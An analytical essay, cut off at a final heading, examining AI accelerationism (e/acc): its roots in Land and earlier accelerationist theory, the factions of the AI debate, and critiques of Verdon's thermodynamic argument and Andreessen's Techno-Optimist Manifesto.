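# AI accelerationism, the claim that technology is neutral, and the charge of naive libertarianism

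## What accelerationism means in AI and where it came from

In AI debates, accelerationism is the view that AI development should go faster. Its best-known form is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022 and uses ideas about physics and free markets to argue for unrestricted AI progress. Supporters expect AI to help end poverty, war and climate change, and they see most regulation as an obstacle. Critics call the position naive libertarianism because, they say, it leaves a powerful technology to the market and makes nobody responsible for its direction.

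The argument combines three separate claims. The first is that the world would be better off with more capable AI sooner. The second, called the value-neutrality thesis, is that artifacts have no moral value in themselves and that only their uses can be good or bad. The third is that markets, rather than governments, should guide which systems companies build.

A person can hold any one of these views without the others. A government that sees AI as an arms race may want faster development and fund it with public money. Someone who thinks AI is neutral, like dynamite, may still want it to require a licence, as dynamite does in most countries. A believer in free markets may think that AI companies would move more slowly if they had to pay for the harm they cause.

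Some people accept only part of accelerationism. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in November 2023, had called himself a "doomer" in a post that August, using the accelerationists' word for people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. In the same post, which Dazed (2023) reproduced, he said he was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level AI.

The claim that technology is neutral fits accelerationism and the charge of naive libertarianism less well than its frequent use suggests. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared the founding texts of three AI camps and read the investor Marc Andreessen, their example of an accelerationist, as equating technology with the good. That view contradicts the claim that technology is neither good nor bad.

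### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Most accelerationists want to reach it quickly, while most of their opponents fear reaching it unprepared.

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people want it to pursue. KPBS (2025) described it as keeping AI from outsmarting humans, which is a bit loose, because a system could outsmart everyone and still be aligned if it pursued the goals people wanted it to. People also disagree about whose goals count. In Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the philosopher Émile Torres complains that people who talk of aligning AI with the values of "humanity" implicitly mean their own values.

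An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The second category includes futures where everyone survives, such as Brennan's example in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* of a dystopia in the style of *1984*.

Libertarianism is the political view that individual liberty and free markets should prevail and that the state should do little.

### The older theory

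The word "accelerationism" is decades older than e/acc. It appears in Roger Zelazny's 1967 science fiction novel *Lord of Light*, and for most of its history it referred to a family of political theories unrelated to AI companies. These theories, which this report calls philosophical accelerationism, hold that capitalism's own momentum can transform society.

Accounts of accelerationism usually start with *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French thinkers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. They described capitalism as a force that dissolves fixed customs, roles and loyalties, which they called deterritorialization. For example, food is no longer just sustenance and sex is no longer tied to marriage, because both become things to sell. But capitalism never dissolves all boundaries, since it keeps replacing old ones with new ones. Deleuze and Guattari asked whether a revolutionary should withdraw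 from the world market or go further in the market's own direction and "accelerate the process", a phrase they took from Nietzsche. Karl Marx had argued similarly in 1848, when he supported free trade because he thought it would hasten the revolution.

Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, took up that passage but dropped the revolution. He presented his talk "Meltdown" at a 1994 conference, according to RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). Land had a cult following for his radical anti-humanism, roughly a refusal to put human beings at the centre of the story. The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of Warwick staff and students, formed around him and mixed French theory with cyberpunk novels and jungle music. They imagined a capitalism that constantly revolutionises itself until it produces an artificial intelligence that surpasses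 and eliminates humanity. They did not mean this as a warning, and Mark Fisher, a member, later described the group's outlook as a celebration of the irrelevance of human agency.

Land left Warwick and moved to Shanghai. Spike Art Magazine recounts that he reappeared in the 2010s among neoreactionary bloggers, who reject democracy and equality. By then his programme was openly pro-market and anti-human. Blaze Media quotes a 2017 essay in which Land saw "no distinction to be made between the destruction of capitalism and its intensification".

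Benjamin Noys, a critic of accelerationism, popularised the term in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010) as a name for theorists who hoped to harness the forces of capitalist production. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams then adopted it for the left, keeping the enthusiasm for technology but rejecting the market. They wanted to take over the technology and infrastructure that capitalism had built, automate much of the work, and use the result to move beyond capitalism. One forerunner they named was Lenin, who thought socialism needed both large-scale capitalist engineering and state planning.

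Fisher wanted to accelerate only the processes that capitalism sets going and then has to obstruct. In a passage that Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) quotes, he insisted that accelerationism "does not mean accelerating any or everything in capitalism willy-nilly".

AI accelerationism is different from militant accelerationism, the far-right doctrine that racial violence should hasten the collapse of society and clear the way for a white ethnostate.

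### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022, a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, posted "Introducing effective accelerationism". According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, some people approved, some criticized it, and several asked what e/acc was. The political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism was now "just a buzzword". That same month, Jezos and three other pseudonymous authors published a newsletter. In July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which they described as a "physics-first view" of the movement.

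The name "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, is a play on effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Many of that movement's leading figures had come to see AI as a grave existential risk. Mother Jones calls e/acc a repudiation of effective altruism.

In December 2023 *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A voice analysis by a forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver supported the match. By then the movement had wealthy supporters. Andreessen and Garry Tan, who heads the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had both put "e/acc" in their social media profiles, and Andreessen had published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" expressing similar views.

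E/acc kept Land's picture of capital as a process that drives itself. Beff describes capitalism as "a form of intelligence" that moves resources towards whichever firms and institutions are useful to civilisation, with nobody in charge of the whole. A footnote credits Land with the same thought. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes a related claim from the movement's manifesto, that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped".

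E/acc reversed accelerationism's answer to who benefits. Land never promised that humans would. In Blaze Media's summary of the older doctrine, acceleration burns away the "human security system" so that a superior artificial intelligence can take its place in the evolutionary chain. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) quotes Andreessen on a version much friendlier to humans: "The techno-capital machine works for us."

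The reversal is clear in Andreessen's writing but rather unclear in Verdon's. Writing as Beff Jezos, he professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expects that intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach the stars. Torres, in Truthdig, quotes Verdon's aim of minimising existential risk "to life itself, as a whole", which a universe of machines without people could satisfy. Yet Verdon and colleagues also write of increasing human flourishing and spreading humanity beyond Earth, so e/acc writings are inconsistent about whether the movement is on the side of human beings.

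The movement's members disagree about how openly to acknowledge Land's influence. Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* points out that Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint". Breland's *Merchants of death* also traces e/acc to Land's writings but finds that e/acc's current proponents keep their distance from him, perhaps because of his far-right politics. Land has expressed support for e/acc.

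### The TESCREAL dispute

Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru tell the family history differently. They place e/acc within a cluster of Silicon Valley ideologies for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL. The letters stand for:

- transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves;
- extropianism, the hope of settling space and creating posthuman minds;
- singularitarianism, the expectation that superhuman intelligence will arrive fairly soon;
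- cosmism, which Brennan treats as a near-synonym of extropianism;
- rationalism, meaning the community that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism, the belief that effects on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Torres argues in Truthdig that e/acc and longtermism are closely related ideologies, despite their disagreements. Both want civilisation to grow enormously and spread through space, would accept non-biological successors to humanity, and fear stagnation. They differ about what to maximise (energy use for e/acc, value for longtermists), how dangerous AGI is, and whether governments should restrain it. On a five-foot-square map of ideologies, Torres would put the two about an inch apart and AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased algorithms and exploited workers,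 about three feet away.

Brennan partly agrees. Someone explaining American politics to a medieval peasant would start with what Republicans and Democrats have in common, such as voting and free speech, and the term TESCREAL gives outsiders to Silicon Valley the same kind of introduction. But Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone taking part in it. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is factual. People who think AI might kill everyone within thirty years make it their priority, while others worry more about something like climate change.

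Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces much of the present scene to the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list whose members included Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. In 1998 Yudkowsky declared that reaching the Singularity "as fast as possible" was the interim meaning of life. By 2023 he was calling for a complete shutdown of frontier AI development. The shared ancestry that Torres describes is real, but it is a poor guide to how fast anyone wants AI to be developed. The groups Torres places close together hold positions ranging from a ban on AGI research to a race towards it.

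### The factions in 2026

The picture of two camps owes a lot to November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Prospect presented the affair as an apparent clash between doomers and accelerationists. Altman was a poor fit for the accelerationist role because he had asked for regulation, as Torres noted at the time in Truthdig.

Oldenburg and Papyshev distinguish three camps: accelerationists, those who fear extinction, and critical AI scholars, who study present harms. Adding the third camp helps, but the borders are still blurry. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) object to the stereotypes of an "ethics" camp and an "alignment" camp, which have a good deal in common.

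Justen gives the fullest account of the camps, up to December 2025. Justen works for a journalism centre that receives money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder on the safety side. Justen splits the safety camp in two. Yudkowsky's wing wants development to stop, while many people around Coefficient Giving think a cautious company at the frontier, such as Anthropic, may do more good than harm. The ethics camp has merged into a broader left-leaning opposition to AI.

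Fewer people call themselves e/acc than at the movement's peak in 2024. The group Justen calls the Tech Right, which includes Andreessen and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has taken up the movement's hostility to regulation. At the end of 2025, this group had more influence in the White House than the populist wing led by Steve Bannon, which distrusts technology companies and worries about jobs and children. When Sacks and his allies tried in July 2025 to penalise states for regulating AI, Bannon and the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren all opposed the measure, which lost 99 to 1.

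Some positions have no organised following. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a transformative but "normal" technology, like electricity. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes accelerating technologies that favour defence and decentralisation, an approach he calls d/acc.

Public anger at AI grew in 2026. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Jasmine Sun, who follows the AI factions, discussed the rise of "AI populists", who see AI as one more way for corporate elites to concentrate power. They have mostly protested and voted against data centres, though someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house and someone else shot at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre.

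Rivalry with China affects all of these positions. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026) contrasts the call to slow down and cooperate globally with the call to beat an adversary, and says that many of the big players want to believe both at once. The two calls came into conflict in June and July 2026. The call to beat an adversary is an argument for speed that doesn't rely on physics or free markets. If AI is a contest between states, a government has as much reason to direct the industry as to leave it alone.

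## The case for building AI faster

Competition with China is a reason to hurry only as long as there is a rival. Verdon and Andreessen give reasons that would apply even if one country had AI to itself. Both recommend free markets and fast development, but Verdon argues from physics and Andreessen from economic growth, so a flaw in Verdon's physics would not weaken Andreessen's argument.

### The argument from physics

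Verdon, writing as Beff, and his co-author bayeslord set out the physics in their "Notes" of July 2022. They describe the text as "quickly put together", and it is a list of short points rather than a proof. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself in ways that capture more of that energy. This is dissipative adaptation, an idea that Verdon and bayeslord take from the physicist Jeremy England.
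2. Life is matter that has become very good at this. It takes in free energy (the part of energy that can do useful work, such as the energy in sunlight or food) and releases most of it as waste heat. Two organisms capture more than one, so life copies itself, and the best copiers spread.
3. Intelligence does the same job faster. An animal that learns where the food is doesn't have to wait for evolution to give it a longer neck.
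4. People form larger units, such as companies and states, which also compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources to the units that are useful to civilisation, so it is a form of intelligence too.
5. Nobody understands such a complicated system well enough to control it from the top. Regulators who try will reduce the variety that the system needs in order to adapt.
6. People should therefore help the process along. Verdon and bayeslord call this following the "will of the universe", towards larger and smarter civilisations that use more energy.

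The physics behind dissipative adaptation includes the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which relates the probability of a process to the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = exp(ΔS / k)

Here ΔS is the entropy the process produces, roughly how much energy spreads out and becomes useless, and k is a constant. Because of the exponential, even a little waste heat makes the reverse process practically impossible, which is why the ash and smoke from a burned log never turn back into wood.

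Verdon and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. The equation doesn't support this, because it only relates a process to its own reverse. Their conclusion requires comparing different processes, such as a fast AI industry and a slow one. The equation also doesn't describe how quickly anything happens. At room temperature, thermodynamics favours diamond turning into graphite, the material in pencils, but diamonds last for billions of years because very strong bonds between their atoms would have to break first. The speed of a change depends on obstacles like these, which for AI include chips, electricity, laws and public opinion.

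Energy use is also an odd measure of success, since a forest fire turns free energy into waste heat much faster than a living forest does. Verdon gave a partial answer when the physicist Stephen Hsu, who largely agrees with him, interviewed him in July 2026 for the Manifold podcast episode *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. Verdon said he wanted to maximise the "coherence time of civilization", meaning how long civilisation can keep itself going. A fire soon burns out, so this measure doesn't reward it.

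Persistence is a better goal, but if the aim is for civilisation to last, speed is good only when it helps civilisation last. The most important question is then whether AI might end civilisation, which Verdon's opponents have been asking all along. Verdon thinks speed helps because an advancing civilisation could settle Mars and defend itself against asteroids. But asteroids large enough to end a civilisation are extremely rare, so they aren't much of a reason to hurry this decade.

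### From what happens to what should happen

Even if the physics were right and the universe tended towards bigger civilisations that consume more, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help. A reader made this objection in a comment under the "Notes", using the example of a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines because it is the will of the universe that her body should return its nutrients to the soil. The doctor may be right about what happens to the nutrients, but that is no reason to let her die.

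Philosophers call this the is-ought problem. Facts about how the world goes don't by themselves determine what anyone should do. Nobody thinks refrigerators are immoral, for example, even though they too work against a natural tendency.

In the Manifold interview, Verdon defended his standard by comparing it with hedonic utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise pleasure and minimise suffering. He thinks many effective altruists hold this view, though he said he didn't know whether all do. He argued that pain evolved to warn an animal that it might die, and that pleasure signals that things are going well. Both signals are unreliable, he said, and slot machines or drugs can trigger them falsely. Verdon would instead maximise persistence, which he thinks the signals track. He proposes measuring it with the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use.

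The complaint about slot machines is a good one, and many philosophers who reject hedonism would agree with it. But it doesn't follow that people should care about whatever their feelings evolved to track. Sexual pleasure evolved because it spreads genes, yet couples who use contraception haven't misunderstood anything. Pain can also matter when it doesn't signal a threat to survival, which is why dentists use anaesthetic.

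Verdon also says that his standard is more objective. When people accuse him of caring too little about humans, he compares the accusation to yelling at Galileo for putting the Sun at the centre. But Galileo was describing where the planets are, not telling anyone how to live. Energy use is objective, but so is mass, and measuring something objectively doesn't show that we ought to increase it.

Verdon doesn't consistently hold to the standard himself. He told Hsu that suffering is not "an objective thing" from a physics standpoint. Later in the same conversation, he imagined a world government using a single powerful AI to manipulate everyone, and said he would rather die than let it happen. He objected that it would stifle progress, but also that it would be "no way to live". The second objection is a good reason to oppose tyranny, but it has nothing to do with thermodynamics, since a tyranny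 could use a great deal of energy.

A related worry is that the future might belong to "zombies", machines that are intelligent but have no inner experience. Verdon and bayeslord tell readers not to worry because conscious forms of intelligence will outcompete unconscious ones, but they give no evidence. Chess programs beat every human player, and hardly anyone thinks the programs are conscious. Without some reason to expect consciousness to win, a universe that scores very well on energy use could contain no conscious beings.

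### Fisher's theorem and the value of variety

Much of the practical advice in the "Notes" is about keeping variance high by leaving companies free to try many different things and not letting governments narrow the range. Verdon and bayeslord support this with a theorem by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher. In their version, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fitness means success at leaving offspring, and variance measures how much it differs between individuals.

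Fisher's theorem is narrower than that, because it covers only the change in average fitness due to natural selection. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, quotes Fisher's clearest wording, in which the genetic variance in fitness equals the increase in average fitness "ascribable to natural selection".

For example, suppose half the organisms in a population have a fitness of 0.9, half have a fitness of 1.1, and offspring are exactly like their parents. Average fitness is 1, and each organism is 0.1 away from it, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. In the next generation, the fitter type makes up 55% of the population, so average fitness is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 1.1, or 1.01. The increase of 0.01 equals the variance.

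Suppose that the fitter type does better because it is selfish. As selfish organisms become more common, everybody has worse neighbours, which lowers everyone's fitness by, say, 0.02. Natural selection still contributes an increase of 0.01, as the theorem requires, but average fitness falls to 0.99. Gardner makes the same point with selfish individuals, whom selection favours even while average fitness falls.

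Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, writes the whole change as a sum of two parts:

change in average fitness = b·Δp + p′·Δb

Here p stands for how common each gene is, b for each gene's average effect on fitness, Δ for a change, and p′ for how common the genes are afterwards. Fisher's theorem covers only b·Δp, the change in average fitness that comes from some genes becoming more common while their effects stay the same. The other term, p′·Δb, covers changes in those effects, caused for example by a worse climate or more selfish neighbours, and it can be negative and outweigh b·Δp. According to Frank, Fisher insisted in 1941 that he had never written about the evolution of average fitness.

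Fisher expected a worsening environment to cancel most of the gains from selection. In a passage that *Host–parasite coevolution* quotes, he thought that the evolution of other organisms probably mattered more than changes in climate. A rabbit that runs faster gains little if the foxes also run faster. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection*, derived a formula for the total change, which needed further terms for mutation and for stabilising selection. Stabilising selection favours individuals close to some middle value, so variety lowers average fitness because individuals far from the middle do worse.

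The theorem supports much less than Verdon and bayeslord want when it is applied to companies. A company's "fitness" is how fast it grows compared with its rivals. It can grow by making something better or, like the selfish organism, by leaving other people with the costs. More variance helps companies find both strategies faster, so the theorem doesn't show that higher fitness means greater welfare.

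When nobody knows which approach will work, it is better to have many people trying different ones. This idea is sensible and doesn't depend on Fisher. In the interview, Verdon put it in terms of exploration and exploitation, a distinction from computer science. Exploitation means using the best method found so far, and exploration means trying others in case one is better. A company or country that only exploits will eventually lose to one that explores. Verdon gave the example of his own company, Extropic, which is trying to build a new kind of AI chip. He said somebody has to try it whether or not it works out.

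### When variety includes disaster

Hsu objected that people who fear AI would happily accept variety as long as the chance of things going very badly for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon answered that they can't have both, because disruptive innovation comes from rare, extreme events. He argued that a society that removes those events will keep its current system from changing, and that a rigid system breaks down when the world changes around it.

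This answer is not convincing. People don't always have to accept rare, extreme disasters to get rare, extreme successes, and venture capital depends on separating the two. An investor who puts a million dollars into each of a hundred start-ups can lose at most a million on any one of them, but can make hundreds of times that on a success. If one failure could bankrupt the investor and everyone else in the city, no sane investor would want more variance. Verdon compares accelerationists to people who put their savings in the market and take calculated risks. Those people do well partly because they spread their savings across many companies, which humanity can't do because it has only one civilisation.

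Evolution can likewise withstand terrible failures because it has millions of organisms and most of them are expendable. An argument from natural selection therefore works best for experiments that can fail separately, such as a drug-discovery model or a new chip, and worst for a system whose failure would affect everyone.

A second difficulty is that selection uses up the variety that Verdon wants to protect. In the example above, the fitter type spreads until it makes up the whole population and the variance is zero. Mutation supplies new variety in nature, and new companies supply it in markets. But if an AI system, or a company that had one, improved itself faster than newcomers could appear, it might crowd out everything else. Dissipative adaptation gives no reason to expect otherwise, since one giant replicator could capture free energy just as well as a thousand competing ones.

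Verdon shares this fear. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI capabilities, because whoever is ahead could predict and control everyone else. He calls a single AI with no serious rivals a "singleton". To prevent one, he wants AI to be open source, people to own their computers and personal AI systems, and a right to computing power similar to the Second Amendment's right to bear arms. He opposes merging AI companies with the state because the combined body would attract people who want power, and corrupting it would be enough to corrupt the whole system.

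These are serious proposals, and the worry about concentrated power is probably the best part of his case, but they require deliberate action. If the market kept AI power spread out on its own, nobody would need a constitutional right to computing power. Verdon says that the market doesn't want a singleton and that Anthropic, which he regards as a company of doomers, is close to building one anyway. Later in the interview, he says that the leaders of AI companies pursued human-level AI because they expected it to be extremely useful and very profitable, which suggests there is strong market demand for it.

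He also says that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance with central control is important. He reasons that because little information reaches the top of a large organisation, little control should flow back down. His model is the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which makes one broad choice and leaves the rest to companies. He accepts that some regulation of AI might eventually make sense, but he thinks that none of the current proposals has the right scope and that no regulation is best until people understand how the technology works.

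That last condition is strange, because not knowing how a technology works is a reason to avoid detailed rules but also a reason to test it before millions of people depend on it.

Verdon said that he created Beff Jezos as a character and deliberately chose the position furthest from the prevailing opinion, to pull the debate in the other direction. His own opinions, he said, might fall somewhere between safety and unlimited acceleration. This makes it a little hard to tell which of his older claims he ever fully believed.

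His slogan in 2026 is still "accelerate or die", meaning that people, companies and countries that slow down will lose to those that don't. This prediction may well be correct. When Hsu imagined half the world slowing AI and the other half going as fast as possible, both men expected the fast half to dominate. But that doesn't show that competing to go faster is good for those who compete, because the selfish organisms in Gardner's example also win, and everyone ends up worse off than before.

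### Growth and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto

The other main defence of speed starts from economic growth rather than thermodynamics. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that "everything good is downstream of growth", since a society that stops growing starts fighting over what it already has. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep producing growth forever.

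Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", but *Fortune* (2023) called his manifesto "a defense of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism". *Fortune*'s description is more accurate, because Andreessen devotes a long passage to markets and lists statism, central planning and socialism among his enemies.

The economics of growth is mostly sound. In the standard economic model, income per person can't keep rising forever unless technology improves. The claim that everything good comes from growth is much less obvious, and Andreessen himself quotes the economist Paul Collier as saying that growth is "not a cure-all". Andreessen's picture of the future is more centered on people than Verdon's. He wants the Earth and other planets to hold 50 billion people or more, each using far more energy than people in rich countries use today, and he calls people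 the ultimate resource.

Andreessen lists past successes as evidence that technology solves problems: the Green Revolution, the mid-20th-century improvement in crops and farming, for starvation; vaccines for pandemics; and the internet for isolation. These are real achievements, but they don't all support his enthusiasm for markets. The Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government paid for the wheat research that began the Green Revolution, and the internet grew out of a network that the US Defense Department funded. Andreessen could reply that markets created the wealth that paid for this work, and he does say that markets pay for basic research. Even so, funders outside the market decided what to work on.

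### Hayek's knowledge problem

Andreessen's main reason for leaving such decisions to markets is the knowledge problem, which he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. To plan an economy, a government would need to know what people want, which materials are available and what every factory could make instead. No one has all this knowledge, which changes every day. Millions of people each hold a small piece of it, often about one place and time.

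Prices allow people to act on this knowledge without anyone collecting it. In a 1945 essay, Hayek gave the example of tin. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a valuable new use for tin, the price rises, and people all over the world use less of it without needing to know why. Andreessen adds that markets produce discoveries as well as coordination, because entrepreneurs look for high prices and try to supply the same goods more cheaply. He calls the market economy "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence", which is close to Verdon's view.

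Verdon and bayeslord make a similar case in the language of control engineering. They compare a regulator to a controller with bad sensors, because information gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy. Regulators also rely on simple models of a chaotic system. Even total surveillance wouldn't help, since regulators would still need a model simple enough for a human to understand.

For most questions about AI, this is a strong argument. No ministry could have worked out in advance which of the thousands of possible uses of a language model would be worth paying for. A government that tried to choose them would be slow and would make expensive mistakes.

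The argument is weaker for judging whether a particular system is dangerous. In the same essay, Hayek allowed that a group of well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, but he argued that much useful knowledge isn't scientific. Knowledge of what the newest models can do is largely scientific, and a handful of companies, rather than millions of buyers and sellers, hold much of it. Andreessen therefore goes further than Hayek when he writes that the centre "knows nothing". Prices also leave out harms to people who are neither buying nor selling, which is where critics of the libertarian view usually start.

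Andreessen also argues that markets protect jobs, because comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Comparative advantage is the economist David Ricardo's idea that even someone who is best at everything gains by trading with others. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary should still hire one, because typing takes time the surgeon could spend operating.

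The idea of comparative advantage is correct, but it doesn't determine what the secretary earns. If an AI system can do the typing for one cent an hour, a secretary who wants to compete may have to accept about the same. Wages would hold up only if computing power stayed scarce and expensive, or if people wanted other people to do some jobs. Either could happen, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee it.

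### AI as a lifesaver

Andreessen describes AI as "a universal problem solver". Most technologies help with one kind of problem, while intelligence helps with nearly all of them, including the problem of inventing other technologies. Verdon makes the same point when he calls AI a technology that produces other technologies. This is why both men think AI's benefits are much larger than those of, say, a better battery, and why they think delaying it would mean losing so much.

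Andreessen expects AI to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". This conclusion holds only if AI would save many lives, a slowdown would delay that benefit, and faster development would not cause more deaths than it prevents. These are empirical questions, and Andreessen offers no evidence on the last one.

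Andreessen's use of the word "murder" is also hard to reconcile with his view of the state. Most people think that killing someone is much worse than failing to save them, and libertarians depend on this distinction more than most. It is why they think the state may forbid you to poison your neighbour but may not force you to pay for your neighbour's medicine. If letting people die for lack of a technology is murder, then a rich investor who doesn't pay for malaria nets seems to be a murderer too, and a government would have an excellent reason to tax him.

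He still has a serious point without that word. People who want to slow AI are asking patients to wait for treatments, and some of those patients will die. Anyone who recommends delay should have to explain what the delay would achieve.

### The 50:1 claim

The most precise argument in the manifesto is about who benefits. Andreessen reports a finding by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the economic value it creates, with the other 98% going to society. If an invention is worth $100, its maker gets $2 and everyone else gets $98. Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio", and ends the proof with "QED". (Strictly, 50:1 is the ratio of the whole value to the maker's share. Other people get 49 times as much as the maker.)

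Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated the extra profits that companies make when they keep some of the returns from innovation. He looked at major industries and at the whole American economy outside farming, and found that companies kept a tiny fraction of the gains. An earlier version, from 2004, covers 1948 to 2001 and puts the share at about 2.2%. Innovators began with around 7% of the gains, and competition then reduced their extra profits by about a fifth each year.

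But Nordhaus measured how companies and their customers divide the gains from higher productivity. He used national statistics on output, prices and profits, which don't subtract harms to third parties. If a factory finds a cheaper process that also poisons a river, the statistics include the gain from cheaper goods but not the damage to the river. Nordhaus, who is best known for his work on the economics of climate change, was well aware of such harms, but this paper wasn't about them.

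The 2% figure measures how people shared the benefits of innovation, on average, over half a century. It doesn't show whether a particular technology is beneficial, because an invention that did more harm than good could still leave its maker with only 2% of the productivity gains.

The figure may not carry over to AI either. Innovators kept so little because competitors copied them and drove prices down. A company whose AI helped it stay ahead of everyone else might keep far more than 2%, and the ratio of society's gains to the company's would be much lower. Verdon worries about this same concentration of power.

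The figure supports Andreessen's view that innovation is valuable, but it also weakens the case for leaving everything to the market. If inventors receive only 2% of the value of their inventions, they have far too little reason to invent, and many worthwhile projects won't attract investors. Economists usually take this as an argument for public research funding.

Andreessen's firm is still promoting the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reposted the podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) answered listeners' questions about it.

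### Why engineers outside AI joined

Few people become accelerationists because of the Crooks theorem. In a sympathetic essay for The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova argues that e/acc restored technologists' pride, which is why it became popular even among those who didn't work on AI.

In the early 2010s, she writes, the public loved technology companies, and founders assumed that software would improve almost anything. One programmer offered a homeless man in New York a choice between $100 and coding lessons with a laptop. The man chose the lessons, learned to code and helped build an app, but two years later he was still homeless. By then people were also angry about rising rents, loneliness and political strife. After the 2016 American election, many politicians blamed technology companies for Donald Trump's victory, and engineers who had thought they were improving the world found that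 their friends and families no longer agreed.

Verdon said in 2023 that engineers at big companies hated themselves because "the whole system tells them that they are bad", and that he wanted an ideology in which engineers and builders were the heroes. He had left his own job at a large technology company, sold his car, moved back in with his parents and borrowed money to start a company.

Asparouhova cites the economic historian Carlota Perez, who describes engineers as the enthusiasts in earlier technological revolutions, with everyone else catching up later. But with AI, some engineers raised the alarm before the technology had done much demonstrable harm. To e/acc's supporters, this looked like the same loss of nerve spreading to the industry's most exciting technology.

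This explains e/acc's appeal rather well, but e/acc could make people feel better and still be wrong. Asparouhova's stronger claim is that e/acc is part of a change for the better in how technologists think. She borrows the investor Peter Thiel's distinction between definite optimists, who have a particular future in mind and work out how to build it, and indefinite optimists, who expect the future to be better without knowing how and so see no reason to plan it. She thinks technologists have become more definite, citing examples such as companies working on nuclear energy and groups that campaign for more housing.

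Those examples fit, but e/acc is harder to classify. Verdon and bayeslord describe their movement as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and argue that nobody can understand the whole system well enough to direct it. Someone who believes that has little reason to make concrete plans for the future, and Thiel calls an optimist without such plans an indefinite optimist. Asparouhova partly concedes this when she writes that e/acc "may not offer the roadmap that definite optimists need".

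Asparouhova also defends its founders against the charge that they ignore danger. Verdon and bayeslord repeatedly said they supported alignment work, and bayeslord called it valuable "reliability engineering". She thought they wanted more people to think carefully about the risks and benefits of new technology.

By 2026 Verdon was giving different advice. He told Hsu that people obsessed with AI doom make it more likely, and that the danger would be much lower if they stopped thinking about it. He calls this "hyperstition", a belief that helps make itself true. His example was researchers who worry about dangerous viruses, study them in a laboratory and accidentally let one out.

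Laboratory accidents do happen, and some AI safety research could backfire in a similar way. But general advice to stop thinking about failure would also apply to car makers thinking about crashes. It is hard to reconcile with support for reliability engineers, who spend most of their time imagining how things will fail.

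## The claim that technology is neither good nor bad

Verdon and Andreessen both argue that AI will do a great deal of good. People who don't want to promise that much often defend fast development with the more modest claim that AI is a tool and tools are neither good nor bad. Andreessen has made this claim too. His June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* describes AI as "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023), he wrote that tools have always helped people both build houses and bludgeon each other, and that any technology "can be used for good or bad".

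Many people find it obvious that technology is neither good nor bad. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes a remark attributed to the linguist Noam Chomsky that compares technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry makes a similar point about GPS, which began as a military technology and now helps people deliver pizzas. Most philosophers of technology disagree with them. But even if Chomsky and Fry are right, the neutrality of technology supports accelerationism much less than it seems to.

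### What the thesis claims

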